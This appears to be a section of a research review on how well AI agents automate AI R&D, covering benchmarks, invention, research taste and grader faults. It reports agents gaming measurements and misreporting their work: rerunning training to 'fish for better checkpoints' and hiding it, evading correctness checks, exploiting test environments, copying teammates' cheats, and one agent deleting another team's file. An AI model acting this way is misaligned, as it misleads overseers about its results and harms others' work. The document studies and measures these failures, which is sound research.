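An agent can also earn most of its score early and then stop improving. On PaperBench, o1 led the human experts in the first hours because it wrote a lot of code quickly while they were presumably still reading the paper. Its scores mostly levelled off after the first hour, and although it would have ranked above the experts in a three-hour test, they had overtaken it by the end of a 36-hour run.

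When an agent stops improving, researchers can find out what it lacks by giving it the missing idea and seeing whether that is enough. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) did this with 19 tasks from the nanoGPT speedrun. Each agent's score was the share of the next record's speed-up, measured in seconds, that it recovered. Some agents got no hint, while others got the improvement as pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English), a description in words, a short paper, or some combination of these.

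With no hint, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speed-up on average. A description in words supplies the idea, but OpenAI's o3-mini still recovered only 16–26% with one. Pseudocode, which also explains how to implement the idea, raised this to 40–43%, and all three hints together gave 46% at best. These early-2025 agents therefore lacked both ideas and the skill to carry them out. One record depended on a new PyTorch feature that may not have been in the models' training data, and giving o3-mini the feature's documentation lowered its score on that record from 10% to 6%.

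Some averages depended on a few good attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mean was comparable to o3-mini's, but its interquartile mean, which ignores the best and worst quarters of the results, was close to zero. It sometimes wrote much faster code but often wrote code that crashed. This inconsistency is a minor problem on this task, because timing the code is enough to find the good attempts.

Partial results were also a poor base for further work. Zhao and colleagues had o3-mini work through the records in order, building each time on its own code instead of the human code. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third. It had recovered about 60% of the second when it started from the human code. An agent that appears able to do 60% of each step may therefore be unable to do three steps in a row, and a person who repairs the code between steps is doing more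 of the work than the average suggests.

Agents have since improved a great deal at this kind of task. In the 2026 Auto-Research Arena tests, the best system found ways to cut the training time of a similar small model by almost two thirds with no hints. Agents evidently soon learned to do what they had failed at in 2025, at least where success can be measured by timing.

Diagnosing problems leaves less room for partial progress. OpenAI tests models on 20 problems from its own work, each of which delayed a major project by at least a day. The model gets the code and logs and has to explain the cause. In December 2025 the best score was 8%, by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If an agent can write most of an employee's code but can't find out why a training run has gone wrong, the company still has to wait for the employee to do it.

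### The record so far

If the warning-sign argument is right, partial scores should soon become full ones. Kernel writing fits this prediction best, since agents went from rarely matching PyTorch's speed on KernelBench to beating PyTorch's automatic optimiser on most of the simplest tasks.

Post-training has moved quickly too. On PostTrainBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 17.1% two months later, and Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 23.2%. *TrainExplorer* (2026), which presents a system for automating post-training, has newer results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B:

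| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol's version | Makers' version |
|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 93.5% | 84.0% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 75.0% | 82.2% |
| Programming | 56.1% | 70.1% |
| Science questions | 30.5% | 33.3% |
| Health advice | 27.5% | 29.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 15.0% | 26.7% |
| Creative writing | 13.6% | 49.2% |
| Weighted average | 36.5% | 44.8% |

The untrained model averages 4.5%, so GPT-5.6 Sol covered 79% of the distance, compared with 57% for GPT-5.5 in the same software. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, which averaged four models, but agents now come close to the makers on several tests where they used to do no better than a good prompt. The clear exception is creative writing, the only one of the seven tests in which a model's answers are judged against another model's, so there is no correct answer to train towards. Claude Opus 4.8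 did much better there, with 37.2%, but scored only 47% on function calling. No agent in the comparison matched the makers on every test.

The makers wanted one model that was good at everything, while the agent trains a separate copy for each test, so beating them on function calling is less of an achievement than it looks. An agent also has to use its ten hours well. In one run on a programming test, Claude Opus 4.5 started a training job on 203,000 examples that would have taken almost 15 hours. The job ran out of time after nearly six, and the agent had to start again with a tenth of the data. It still raised the model's score from 0 to 37.3%, for $4.62 in model fees. Better planning alone would probably have improved that result, so partial successes like this one are likely candidates for quick progress.

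Progress on other tests has been slower or harder to follow. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on MLE-bench and one percentage point lower on PaperBench. One release without a gain is weak evidence of a plateau, especially since GPT-5.2 set a record on OpenAI's test of reproducing its employees' code changes. Readers also can't directly compare the newer scores with the first ones, because OpenAI now uses 30 of MLE-bench's 75 contests and 10 of PaperBench's 20 papers, which it chose partly for their small data files.

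A test that gives no partial credit avoids some of these difficulties. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, few of them related to AI research, and counts a project as a success only if human judges find the agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% at the test's release to 4.2%, and then to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. The newest models also had better software around them, which accounts for part of this roughly sixfold increase.

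Complete success can rise late and fast because it requires getting many items right in the same attempt. The typical *PAPERBENCHX* checklist has 38 items. An agent that got each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 38 right in $0.95^{38}$, or 14%, of attempts. At 99% per item, it would get all 38 right in 68% of attempts. Raising the partial score by four percentage points would make complete success almost five times as common. The actual rise would be more gradual, because real items depend on one another and Wu and colleagues require only more than 90% of the points for complete success.

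Their ten models show a hint of this pattern. The five with average scores between 41% and 53% fully reproduced five to seven papers each, and higher averages within that group brought no clear gain. The four above that, averaging 55–59%, reproduced 9 to 13. The numbers are small, but they suggest that agents may still be getting closer to full reproductions when their rate of complete success is flat. They don't show what is holding agents back. If the failures are mostly scattered errors, better models should soon finish many of the 71 papers that no model has yet reproduced. But if agents mainly lack the judgement to notice that a result is wrong, their average scores could keep rising while most of those papers remain unreproduced.

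## Whether agents can find new methods as well as tune existing ones

In most AI R&D tasks, people have already decided what to improve and how to measure it, so an agent can score well by combining known techniques and adjusting their settings. AI has also advanced through new methods, which change how a model works or learns and also help with other models and data. If agents can only tune existing methods, people will still have to find new ones, however fast the agents work.

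### Reinventing a published technique

Epoch AI's InnovationEval gives agents a complete research project. They must invent a method that works as well as the one in a recent paper that the models cannot have seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first version, which uses a paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way for a language model to learn from its own mistakes.

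Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model one score for a whole answer. If a program fails because of a single bad line, the score doesn't show which line it was. SDPO gives the model its failed attempt together with feedback, such as an error message, and has it re-estimate how likely each word of the attempt is. Training then moves the probabilities the model produces without feedback towards these new estimates, so each word gets its own training signal.

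Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat, with no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, analyse the results and decide when to stop. Owen and Bye compared each model's improvement over that method with SDPO's, which is equivalent to a scale where the existing method scores 0% and SDPO scores 100%.

Fable 5's technique did not improve on the baseline. Sol's reached 35% on a generous count, but it made training significantly slower, and a slower technique is little use if the old one would have caught up in the same time. Sol's technique reached 15% when compared at similar running times and counting only gains within the task's rules. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

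The agents' own write-ups made their work look much better than it was. When the models struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, because random variation can make the best of several runs look like an improvement. Their reasoning shows that both knew this would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the models' mechanisms in detail, even though the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the models had drawn on. Owen and Bye point out that a person would have to check all such research carefully, which reduces the value of using agents for it.

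Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished the study. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, which should have made the task much easier, but they still fell short of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned the technique in its account of the work, although it had searched the starting code for its name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. In a separate test, the researchers gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it also failed to match the original result.

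In these extra runs, Fable 5.1 had an idea that was known to work and dropped it. That doesn't fit the common view that agents are good engineers who only lack ideas.

SDPO is a demanding target, though, because it is an idea that succeeded, and most research projects produce nothing as good. A competent human researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might also have fallen short. With only one paper tested, we also can't tell how much the result depends on the choice of paper. Owen and Bye plan to expand the test and note that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have.

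### A research question with no score to raise

InnovationEval gave agents a number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, introduces a test without one, called "shadow evaluation". An agent gets the central question of an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote that paper grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

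Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two research questions, how to control the persona that a chatbot adopts and how to detect changes in the data that reach a model built for tables. For each question, an agent had six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 for model use and further credit for GPUs. People fixed a software bug and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no advice on the research.

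The persona paper scored 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the paper on tables scored 1, a "strong reject". The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 expert collaborators had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the authors' own, and the authors found a few minor results interesting.

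The agents tested those hypotheses poorly. Each first tried its most ambitious idea on a small dataset that it had picked by hand or made up, and dropped the idea when the test failed. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. It used just over a third of its model budget, and the other agent used about 40%. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tables, objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success.

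Each agent also had an AI reviewer for its drafts, and the reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the faults that the human graders later found most serious, but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The experiment can't show whether AI reviewers are good enough to use as graders in training, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right.

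Cong Lu, who helped create an earlier research system called the AI Scientist, thinks the set-up was too loose. He said that software which constrains the agents more tightly would easily have solved some of the problems, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of a *Nature* news story. Kirgis and colleagues had expected this kind of objection and repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. They saw nearly all the same failures.

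The repeat makes it unlikely that one faulty piece of software explains the result. But it only partly answers Lu, because Codex is also a general-purpose tool and does not lead an agent through the stages of a research project. Stricter software could have enforced the page limit, which both papers broke, and the 48 hours of exploration that the instructions called for, which an AI assistant had the power to waive. It is harder to see how such software would have made the agents choose better data or recognise which failed idea was worth retrying.

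The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. There were also only two projects. However, bias would have to be large to explain scores as low as 1 and 2.

Agents have done better in blind peer review. One of three papers by the AI Scientist scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. A paper by another system, Zochi, got into the main programme of a leading language-research conference. People helped prepare Zochi's manuscript and answer the reviewers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), which presents the AI Scientist, describes an automated reviewer whose feedback agrees with average expert opinion.

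But acceptance is weak evidence of good research. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the accepted ones. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers as favourable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality.

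### Methods that have to work in several settings

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests invention on a larger scale, with 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, the agent may rewrite only one component of a system, such as the rule that updates a model's parameters after each training step. A cap on model size and fixed training settings stop the agent from winning with a bigger model or a longer run. The agent sees the code of at least three strong human methods, and its own method has to work under at least three conditions, such as different datasets or model sizes.

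On each measure, the worst of the human methods scores 0 and the best scores 0.5. Where performance has no natural upper limit, the score is

$$s = \frac{2}{1 + 3^{-d}} - 1$$

Here $d$ is the agent's lead over the worst human method, divided by the best human method's lead over that same method. An agent with twice the best human lead has $d = 2$ and scores 0.8. Lyu and colleagues combine the settings with a geometric mean, so strong results in some settings can't make up for failing in another. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.4, which is below the best human method even though the agent clearly beat that method in two of the three settings.

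Five models attempted the full set, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They were far from reliably matching the human methods, even when given the code for those methods, and they were noticeably better at tuning than at inventing. Human experts who assessed the agents' work found new mechanisms were rare and often weakly justified. Giving the agents more attempts, computing power or background information did not by itself solve the problem. Lyu and colleagues think the agents' main weakness is in planning experiments and working out what the results support, as well as in proposing methods.

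FrontierML, a newer benchmark from Synthetic Sciences, gives agents 12 hours and access to H100 GPUs for 25 machine-learning research problems. The agents have to develop their own experiments and measures of success. All five models in the first evaluation fell below the target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (November 2026).

### Beating code that people have published

Agents do much better when they have to improve on one piece of existing code. FrontierCS 2, from the University of California, Berkeley, uses 48 published computer science papers and removes the code for each paper's main contribution. The agent has five hours, without internet access, to write code that beats the deleted version. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 22.

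The agent can see from the remaining code what the missing part has to do, and a model may have learned about some of the papers in training. But remembering a method is not enough to beat the original version of it. The result also matches Infrathon, where Opus 5.5 wrote a compression program that outperformed a published method.

*SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on larger building tasks. Agents start from minimal code and have 4 to 12 hours to build one of six systems, such as a program that trains a language model from scratch or one that serves a large model to users. Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human-built system on all six. It scored 1.25 on an overall index, while the other ten agents averaged 0.60. The human systems were mostly general-purpose software and published recipes, while the agents could design for the test's exact hardware and time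 limit.

Meta's Mini-Frontier-Lab covers similar work, with 29 tasks that range from training a new model to serving a finished assistant, but agents do far worse on it. Faisal (2026), in *Meta Hands AI Agents the Keys to an AI Lab*, reports that the best agent, running Claude Fable 5.2, reached the expert standard in 3.4% of its attempts. All the agents together reached it in five of 464 attempts. Fable 5.2 is one of the strongest public models, so the difference from Zhou and colleagues' results probably comes from the tasks and from where each test sets the human standard.

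### Choosing experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure part of research judgement, also called research taste, separately from coding. They gave models eight research problems, in areas such as selecting training data and predicting human preferences, and tested how well the models designed experiments and interpreted the results.

The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, another agent that always runs on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 and reports back. The Researcher reads the report and designs the next experiment, and this continues until the experiments have used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours have passed. Twenty-four human experts did the same job with the same Coder and limits, after 4 to 16 paid hours of reading about the field. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret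 results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much GPU time the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. Two runs rarely end at the same score, so they used the lower of the two final scores, $s$:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{GPU hours the expert needed to reach } s}{\text{GPU hours the model needed to reach } s}$$

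Suppose the expert's final score is 1 after 40 hours. If the model reaches 1 after 20 hours, its multiplier is 2, however much it improves afterwards. If the model has only reached 0.5 after 40 hours, and the expert reached 0.5 in 10, its multiplier is 0.25. The overall multiplier is the geometric mean over runs and tasks. Because the multiplier doesn't count progress a model makes after reaching the expert's final score, Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the result using Opus 5.0's own multiplier relative to the experts.

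On this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts' best attempts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 is probably ahead, but its lead could be small. It attempted seven of the eight tasks and refused the other. Its average run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's, so a company could afford many more runs.

On TasteVal, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores, measured as a multiple of the expert's, have not accelerated, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period. The newest models therefore reach a good solution much faster, but the quality of their final solutions has kept rising at the same rate. Whether TasteVal is evidence that research judgement is accelerating depends on which of the two measures is used.

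Using the same Coder for everyone stops a model's own coding skill from affecting its score directly. But the Researcher never sees the code, so it can't spot bugs or get ideas from writing it, as researchers normally can. Jaffe and Sherburn found no evidence that this arrangement held the models back compared with a single agent doing everything. It may hold human experts back more if they are used to working in their own code. The Coder also has to fill in whatever the Researcher's description leaves open, which probably helps a vague Researcher more than a precise one.

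TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to be easy to check, with quick feedback. They acknowledge that this may overstate progress towards automating research judgement. They also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, assuming that it continues and holds for real AI development. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance that better research taste alone could drive runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. That assumption is strong because research taste in the model includes deciding which questions to pursue, which TasteVal doesn't test.

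### Judging and designing research

METR's judgement tasks come closer to that choice, and models do worse on them. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Designing an evaluation is itself AI research. The designer has to decide what is worth measuring and foresee how a model might score well without having the ability in question. An agent can't improve such a design by running it repeatedly, because a score from a trial run doesn't show whether the evaluation measures anything important.

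Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which suggests that they have trouble both producing and assessing work. Anthropic tested how well models assess AI research with TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for safety research. For each pair, the model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 did so 60% of the time at its highest effort setting and 48% at a low one. Guessing would give 50%, and Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark 77% of the time.

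With only 92 pairs, the standard error on a score of 60% is about five percentage points, so Fable 5 was at best somewhat better than guessing. The researchers' own initial preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Agreement rose substantially only after they had discussed the proposals and Anthropic had dropped the scores they felt unsure about. A benchmark built from such preferences can measure whether a model agrees with experts, but not whether the experts prefer the better projects.

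*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that people published in the same four fields. The proposals matched those papers much less well than the papers matched one another. The agents struggled most to turn a direction that a field was working on into the concrete approaches it went on to pursue. This comparison has a similar limit, because even a brilliant proposal would count as a mismatch if nobody else had thought of it.

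Models look stronger on smaller choices. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a blog post, describes Anthropic's test on real research sessions. Claude Opus 4.7's proposed next step was judged better than the researcher's in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60%. A person had already chosen the project in those sessions, so the model only had to propose the next step.

### Whether the results conflict

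The tests differ in how much people decided in advance and in what the agents had to match.

| Test | What people supplied | Standard to match | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Problem, measure and coding agent | Best attempt by recruited experts | 2.3 times as efficient |
| FrontierCS 2 | A paper's code with the key part missing | The authors' own code | 28 of 48 tasks |
| InnovationEval | Measure and existing method | One successful published technique | 15% of its gain at equal running time |
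| MLS-Bench | Component, measures and human methods | Best human method, in several settings | Not reliably matched |
| Shadow evaluation | Research question | Acceptance at a leading conference | 2 out of 6 |
| METR's design task | Request for a new evaluation | Usefulness to METR's staff | None useful |

The TasteVal and InnovationEval results conflict much less than they appear to. An agent can use 40 GPU-hours better than an expert by trying sensible known techniques in a good order, without inventing anything. TasteVal rewards that, while InnovationEval required a technique as good as one that had earned its own paper.

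The argument from checkable tasks explains only part of the pattern. The agents in InnovationEval and MLS-Bench could measure their results and still fell short. Checking an idea on these benchmarks meant training a model, which takes far longer than timing a kernel, and the agents had to beat methods that people had already greatly improved.

How agents handle failed experiments may explain more. When a problem has many reasonable solutions, dropping a weak idea quickly saves GPU time, which TasteVal rewards. On an open question, the best idea may fail its first test because the test was too small or the code was wrong. The shadow agents gave up their most ambitious hypotheses after failures like these, and Fable 5.1 gave up SDPO the same way. Agents could therefore be excellent at choosing the next experiment and still poor at deciding when a line of research is finished.

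Some of the gap also comes from the models' age. The shadow evaluation used Opus 4.8 and MLS-Bench used Opus 4.6, while the best results on TasteVal and FrontierCS 2 came from Opus 5.5. If TasteVal's recent trend is right, a model six months older would be about a quarter as efficient as Opus 5.5 and 0.6 times as efficient as the experts. Age can't be the whole explanation, because models that already knew about SDPO still couldn't match it, and METR's staff found no useful evaluation designs as late as November 2026.

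The evidence conflicts on whether agents can carry out a research idea once they have it. Kirgis and colleagues found the engineering nearly faultless, and Zhou and colleagues saw Opus 5.5 build complete training systems in hours. Yet Fable 5 could not match SDPO's results even when given the paper, and agents almost never reached the expert standard in Mini-Frontier-Lab. Getting an experiment to run is probably much easier than getting the full benefit of a new technique, which can depend on details that a paper mentions only briefly.

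People also disagree about what counts as a new method. Lyu and colleagues found that agents mostly recombine familiar parts, but human researchers do a lot of that too. SDPO, for example, combines two older ideas, reinforcement learning and training one model to imitate another. For AI development, it matters more whether the combination still helps on other models and at larger scales. MLS-Bench tests part of this directly, and the agents' weak results on it are better evidence against their inventiveness than any judgement about originality.

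Agents' weakness at finding new methods matters less if AI companies need few of them. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving results on well-defined measures. If most of it is improving such results, agents that can only tune existing methods could take over a large share of the work.

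## When a higher score is not a real improvement

An agent that can only raise a well-defined number is still useful, as long as the number rises because the work improved. The score can also rise because the agent fooled the grader, got lucky, remembered a published answer, or took a test that covered too little, while other faults make scores too low.

### Faults in the grader

Reward hacking means raising the measured score without doing what the task was meant to test. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write kernels and an evolutionary search to improve them. Sakana claimed speed-ups as high as 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2025), but outsiders could not confirm them. One user found that the system's code ran three times slower, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*,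 a reposted news report. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice, with very different results.

*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that Sakana admitted its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. A search that keeps whatever scores best can exploit such a flaw without looking for it. Once one kernel happens to exploit the flaw, it outscores the kernels that don't, and the search builds on it. Sakana later presented a more robust benchmark, with more varied test conditions, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*.

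METR found the same problem in 2025. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, an engineer's attempt to repeat the finding, reports that some models, especially OpenAI's o3, often exploited RE-Bench's test environment instead of doing the work. Cheating was most common on the task of speeding up a fine-tuning script, where METR had seen it in nearly every run. METR caught cases by monitoring the models' written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that the models knew users did not want this and cheated anyway, so the cause was not simply unclear instructions.

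Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows eight of the 20 models, and four of the figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

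| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The scenarios are ordinary jobs for an agent, spread over 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a file another team was using. That is bad behaviour, but nothing like it would inflate a kernel's measured speed. The cheating rates therefore show which models take forbidden shortcuts, but they are only a rough guide to how far to trust those models' benchmark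 scores.

Even a low rate of cheating matters in a long search. If 4.1% of attempts involved cheating, independently of one another, 100 attempts would have a more than 98% chance of including at least one cheat. At a rate of 0.8%, the chance would be 55%. Because the search keeps the best score, a cheat that gets past the checks has a good chance of being selected.

Agents also copy each other's cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the shared record of teammates' work was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents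 that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among the others. This is a serious risk for systems like Amazon's kernel search, in which agents build on an archive of earlier results, and marking a cheat as a failure is not enough to prevent copying if other agents can still read it.

Some benchmark builders now assume that agents will look for flaws. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) has 722 kernel tasks and a judge that runs outside the agent's workspace and does all the timing. The judge generates its practice inputs and final inputs from two different secret numbers, so an agent can't prepare for the final test. It also flags suspicious code and any speed-up that the hardware could not deliver. It flagged 54 of 10,633 graded submissions, which people then inspected.

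To see whether the precautions mattered, the researchers removed some of them. With fixed inputs, one answer appeared to run 5,309 times as fast as the original because it reused a stored result. On new inputs it was still 20 times as fast, so the agent had also made a large real improvement. Other cheats may have gone unnoticed. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in its tests and treats the counts as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

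### Luck

Training a model involves random choices, such as the network's starting values and the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and a different seed gives a slightly different result. Suppose an agent makes a useless change and then runs the script ten times with different seeds. If the results follow a bell curve, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the curve that lies below a point $x$ standard deviations above the average, then all ten results fall below that point with probability $\Phi(x)^{10}$. The best result is equally likely to land on either side of the point where

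$$\Phi(x)^{10} = 0.5, \quad \text{so} \quad \Phi(x) \approx 0.933 \quad \text{and} \quad x \approx 1.50$$

The best of ten identical runs will, on average, be 1.54 standard deviations better than the average run. Suppose an agent makes a change that has no effect on a script's speed. If the script takes 100 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 4, the fastest of ten runs will take about 94 seconds. An agent that compares this with the usual 100 seconds will report a 6% improvement. After 100 runs, the same change will seem to save 10%. The agents in InnovationEval produced some of their apparent progress this way.

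The remedy is to pick the best version, then rerun it with fresh seeds and ignore the runs that led to the choice. The time for a useless change will then return to about 100 seconds. A held-out test guards against luck with the test examples by scoring the chosen version on examples that played no part in the choice. This works only if the agent can't see the held-out score and try again, because otherwise those examples would become part of the search.

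Fresh seeds get expensive when the gain is small. If the standard deviation is $\sigma$ and the real gain is $d$, then making the gain twice as large as its standard error takes roughly

$$n = 8\left(\frac{\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

runs of each version. In the example, confirming a saving of 4 seconds takes 8 runs of each version, and confirming a saving of 1 second takes 128. An agent can easily time a kernel that often. Few companies would repeat a large training run even eight times, so small gains in training are the hardest to trust.

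Noise affects the reference solutions too. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) compares the ordinary solutions in four code-speed benchmarks with each benchmark's supposedly faster ones. After 30 runs of each solution, more than 93% of the tasks showed no statistically significant difference in speed. On those tasks, matching the "fast" solution is no evidence that an agent can make code faster.

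Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, checked three benchmarks in which agents speed up real software projects. They ran the reference solutions three times on each of four types of cloud machine and counted the tasks whose reference solution held up in every run.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reference always faster than the original | Reference always meets the benchmark's own rule |
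|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

SWE-Perf's median reference solution changed the running time by only 0.03%, so tiny fluctuations could decide the result. In the other two benchmarks, the median reference solution cut running time by more than half. GSO still lost many tasks because its strict rule generally requires each test to stay at least 1.2 times as fast.

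Agents' results vary even more than the timings do. Budanaz and colleagues ran the same agent 20 times on one task. It used four different algorithms across those runs, and its results ranged from 0.51 to 100 times the original speed. They calculate that a comparison with one run on each of 40 kernels can reliably detect a speed difference only if it is at least about 1.3-fold to 2-fold. Their judge counts a speed-up only when a statistical test supports it, which guards against noisy timing but not against a lucky run by the agent. On Accelerate Bench, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 2 points more than GPT-6 Astra, but Liu and colleagues report that repeated runs of Astra had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the gap doesn't show which agent is better.

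### Remembered answers

A model trained on a published solution may be able to reproduce it without being able to discover it independently. GPT-6 Astra probably relied on recall when it partly reproduced SDPO on InnovationEval. A score earned this way is weak evidence that a model can invent new methods. An agent that knows the literature is still useful to a company, but recall alone cannot produce a method that nobody has published.

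Agents can also look up answers during a test. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task using information it was not meant to have and would not have in the real situation. It found examples on SWE-bench Verified. Cutting off internet access prevents most of this, but agents can still recall answers from their training data.

Epoch AI chose a paper newer than the models' training data, but this limits recall only until newer models come out. Accelerate Bench instead uses problems without a known solution, and Budanaz and colleagues wrote 181 of their 722 kernels themselves. Gray Swan keeps its test items private.

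### Narrow tests and slow baselines

KernelBench originally checked kernels on random numbers between 0 and 1. One task is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The test contained no negative numbers, so the correct output was the same as the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that skipped the calculation when the input was the tested size, which gave an apparent speed-up of 374 times. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) caught this with hidden tests that included negative, very small and larger numbers. Testing other sizes would not have exposed it, because the kernel computed ReLU correctly at any other size.

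Programmers often have good reasons to tune a kernel for particular input sizes, and Zhang and colleagues accept this as normal practice. It becomes a problem when someone reports the result as a general speed-up. Suppose a kernel is 3 times as fast as the baseline at the two sizes in the test and 0.8 times as fast at eight others. Its score is 3, but its geometric mean speed-up over all ten sizes is 1.04. A company gets the full benefit if it uses only the two tested sizes, but almost none if it uses all ten equally.

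HPCAgent-Bench draws sizes at random from a stated range for this reason. In one task, agents could read the code that generated practice inputs and see that it always put the item they had to find in the same region. Twelve final answers searched that region first and failed when the judge placed a match earlier. The researchers also ran finished code on a second type of machine, leaving out the 29% of C answers that relied on features of the first machine's processor. In each of four languages, 93–99% of the remaining answers stayed correct, and the kernels with the largest speed-ups on one machine mostly had the largest on the other.

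Tests can also miss what makes code usable. In 2025 METR gave an agent a small set of tasks from real software projects. The agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review.

A slow baseline inflates scores even if the agent does nothing wrong. KernelBench timed PyTorch without TF32, a standard setting that makes matrix multiplication much faster on recent NVIDIA GPUs with almost no loss of accuracy. An agent could beat that baseline largely by using the faster hardware units TF32 turns on. With TF32 on and the hidden tests added, GPT-5.5's average fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times. The baseline alone affected 21.2% of the problems and the hidden tests alone affected 11.6%, so the missing setting distorted more results than the models' shortcuts did.

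### Scores that are too low

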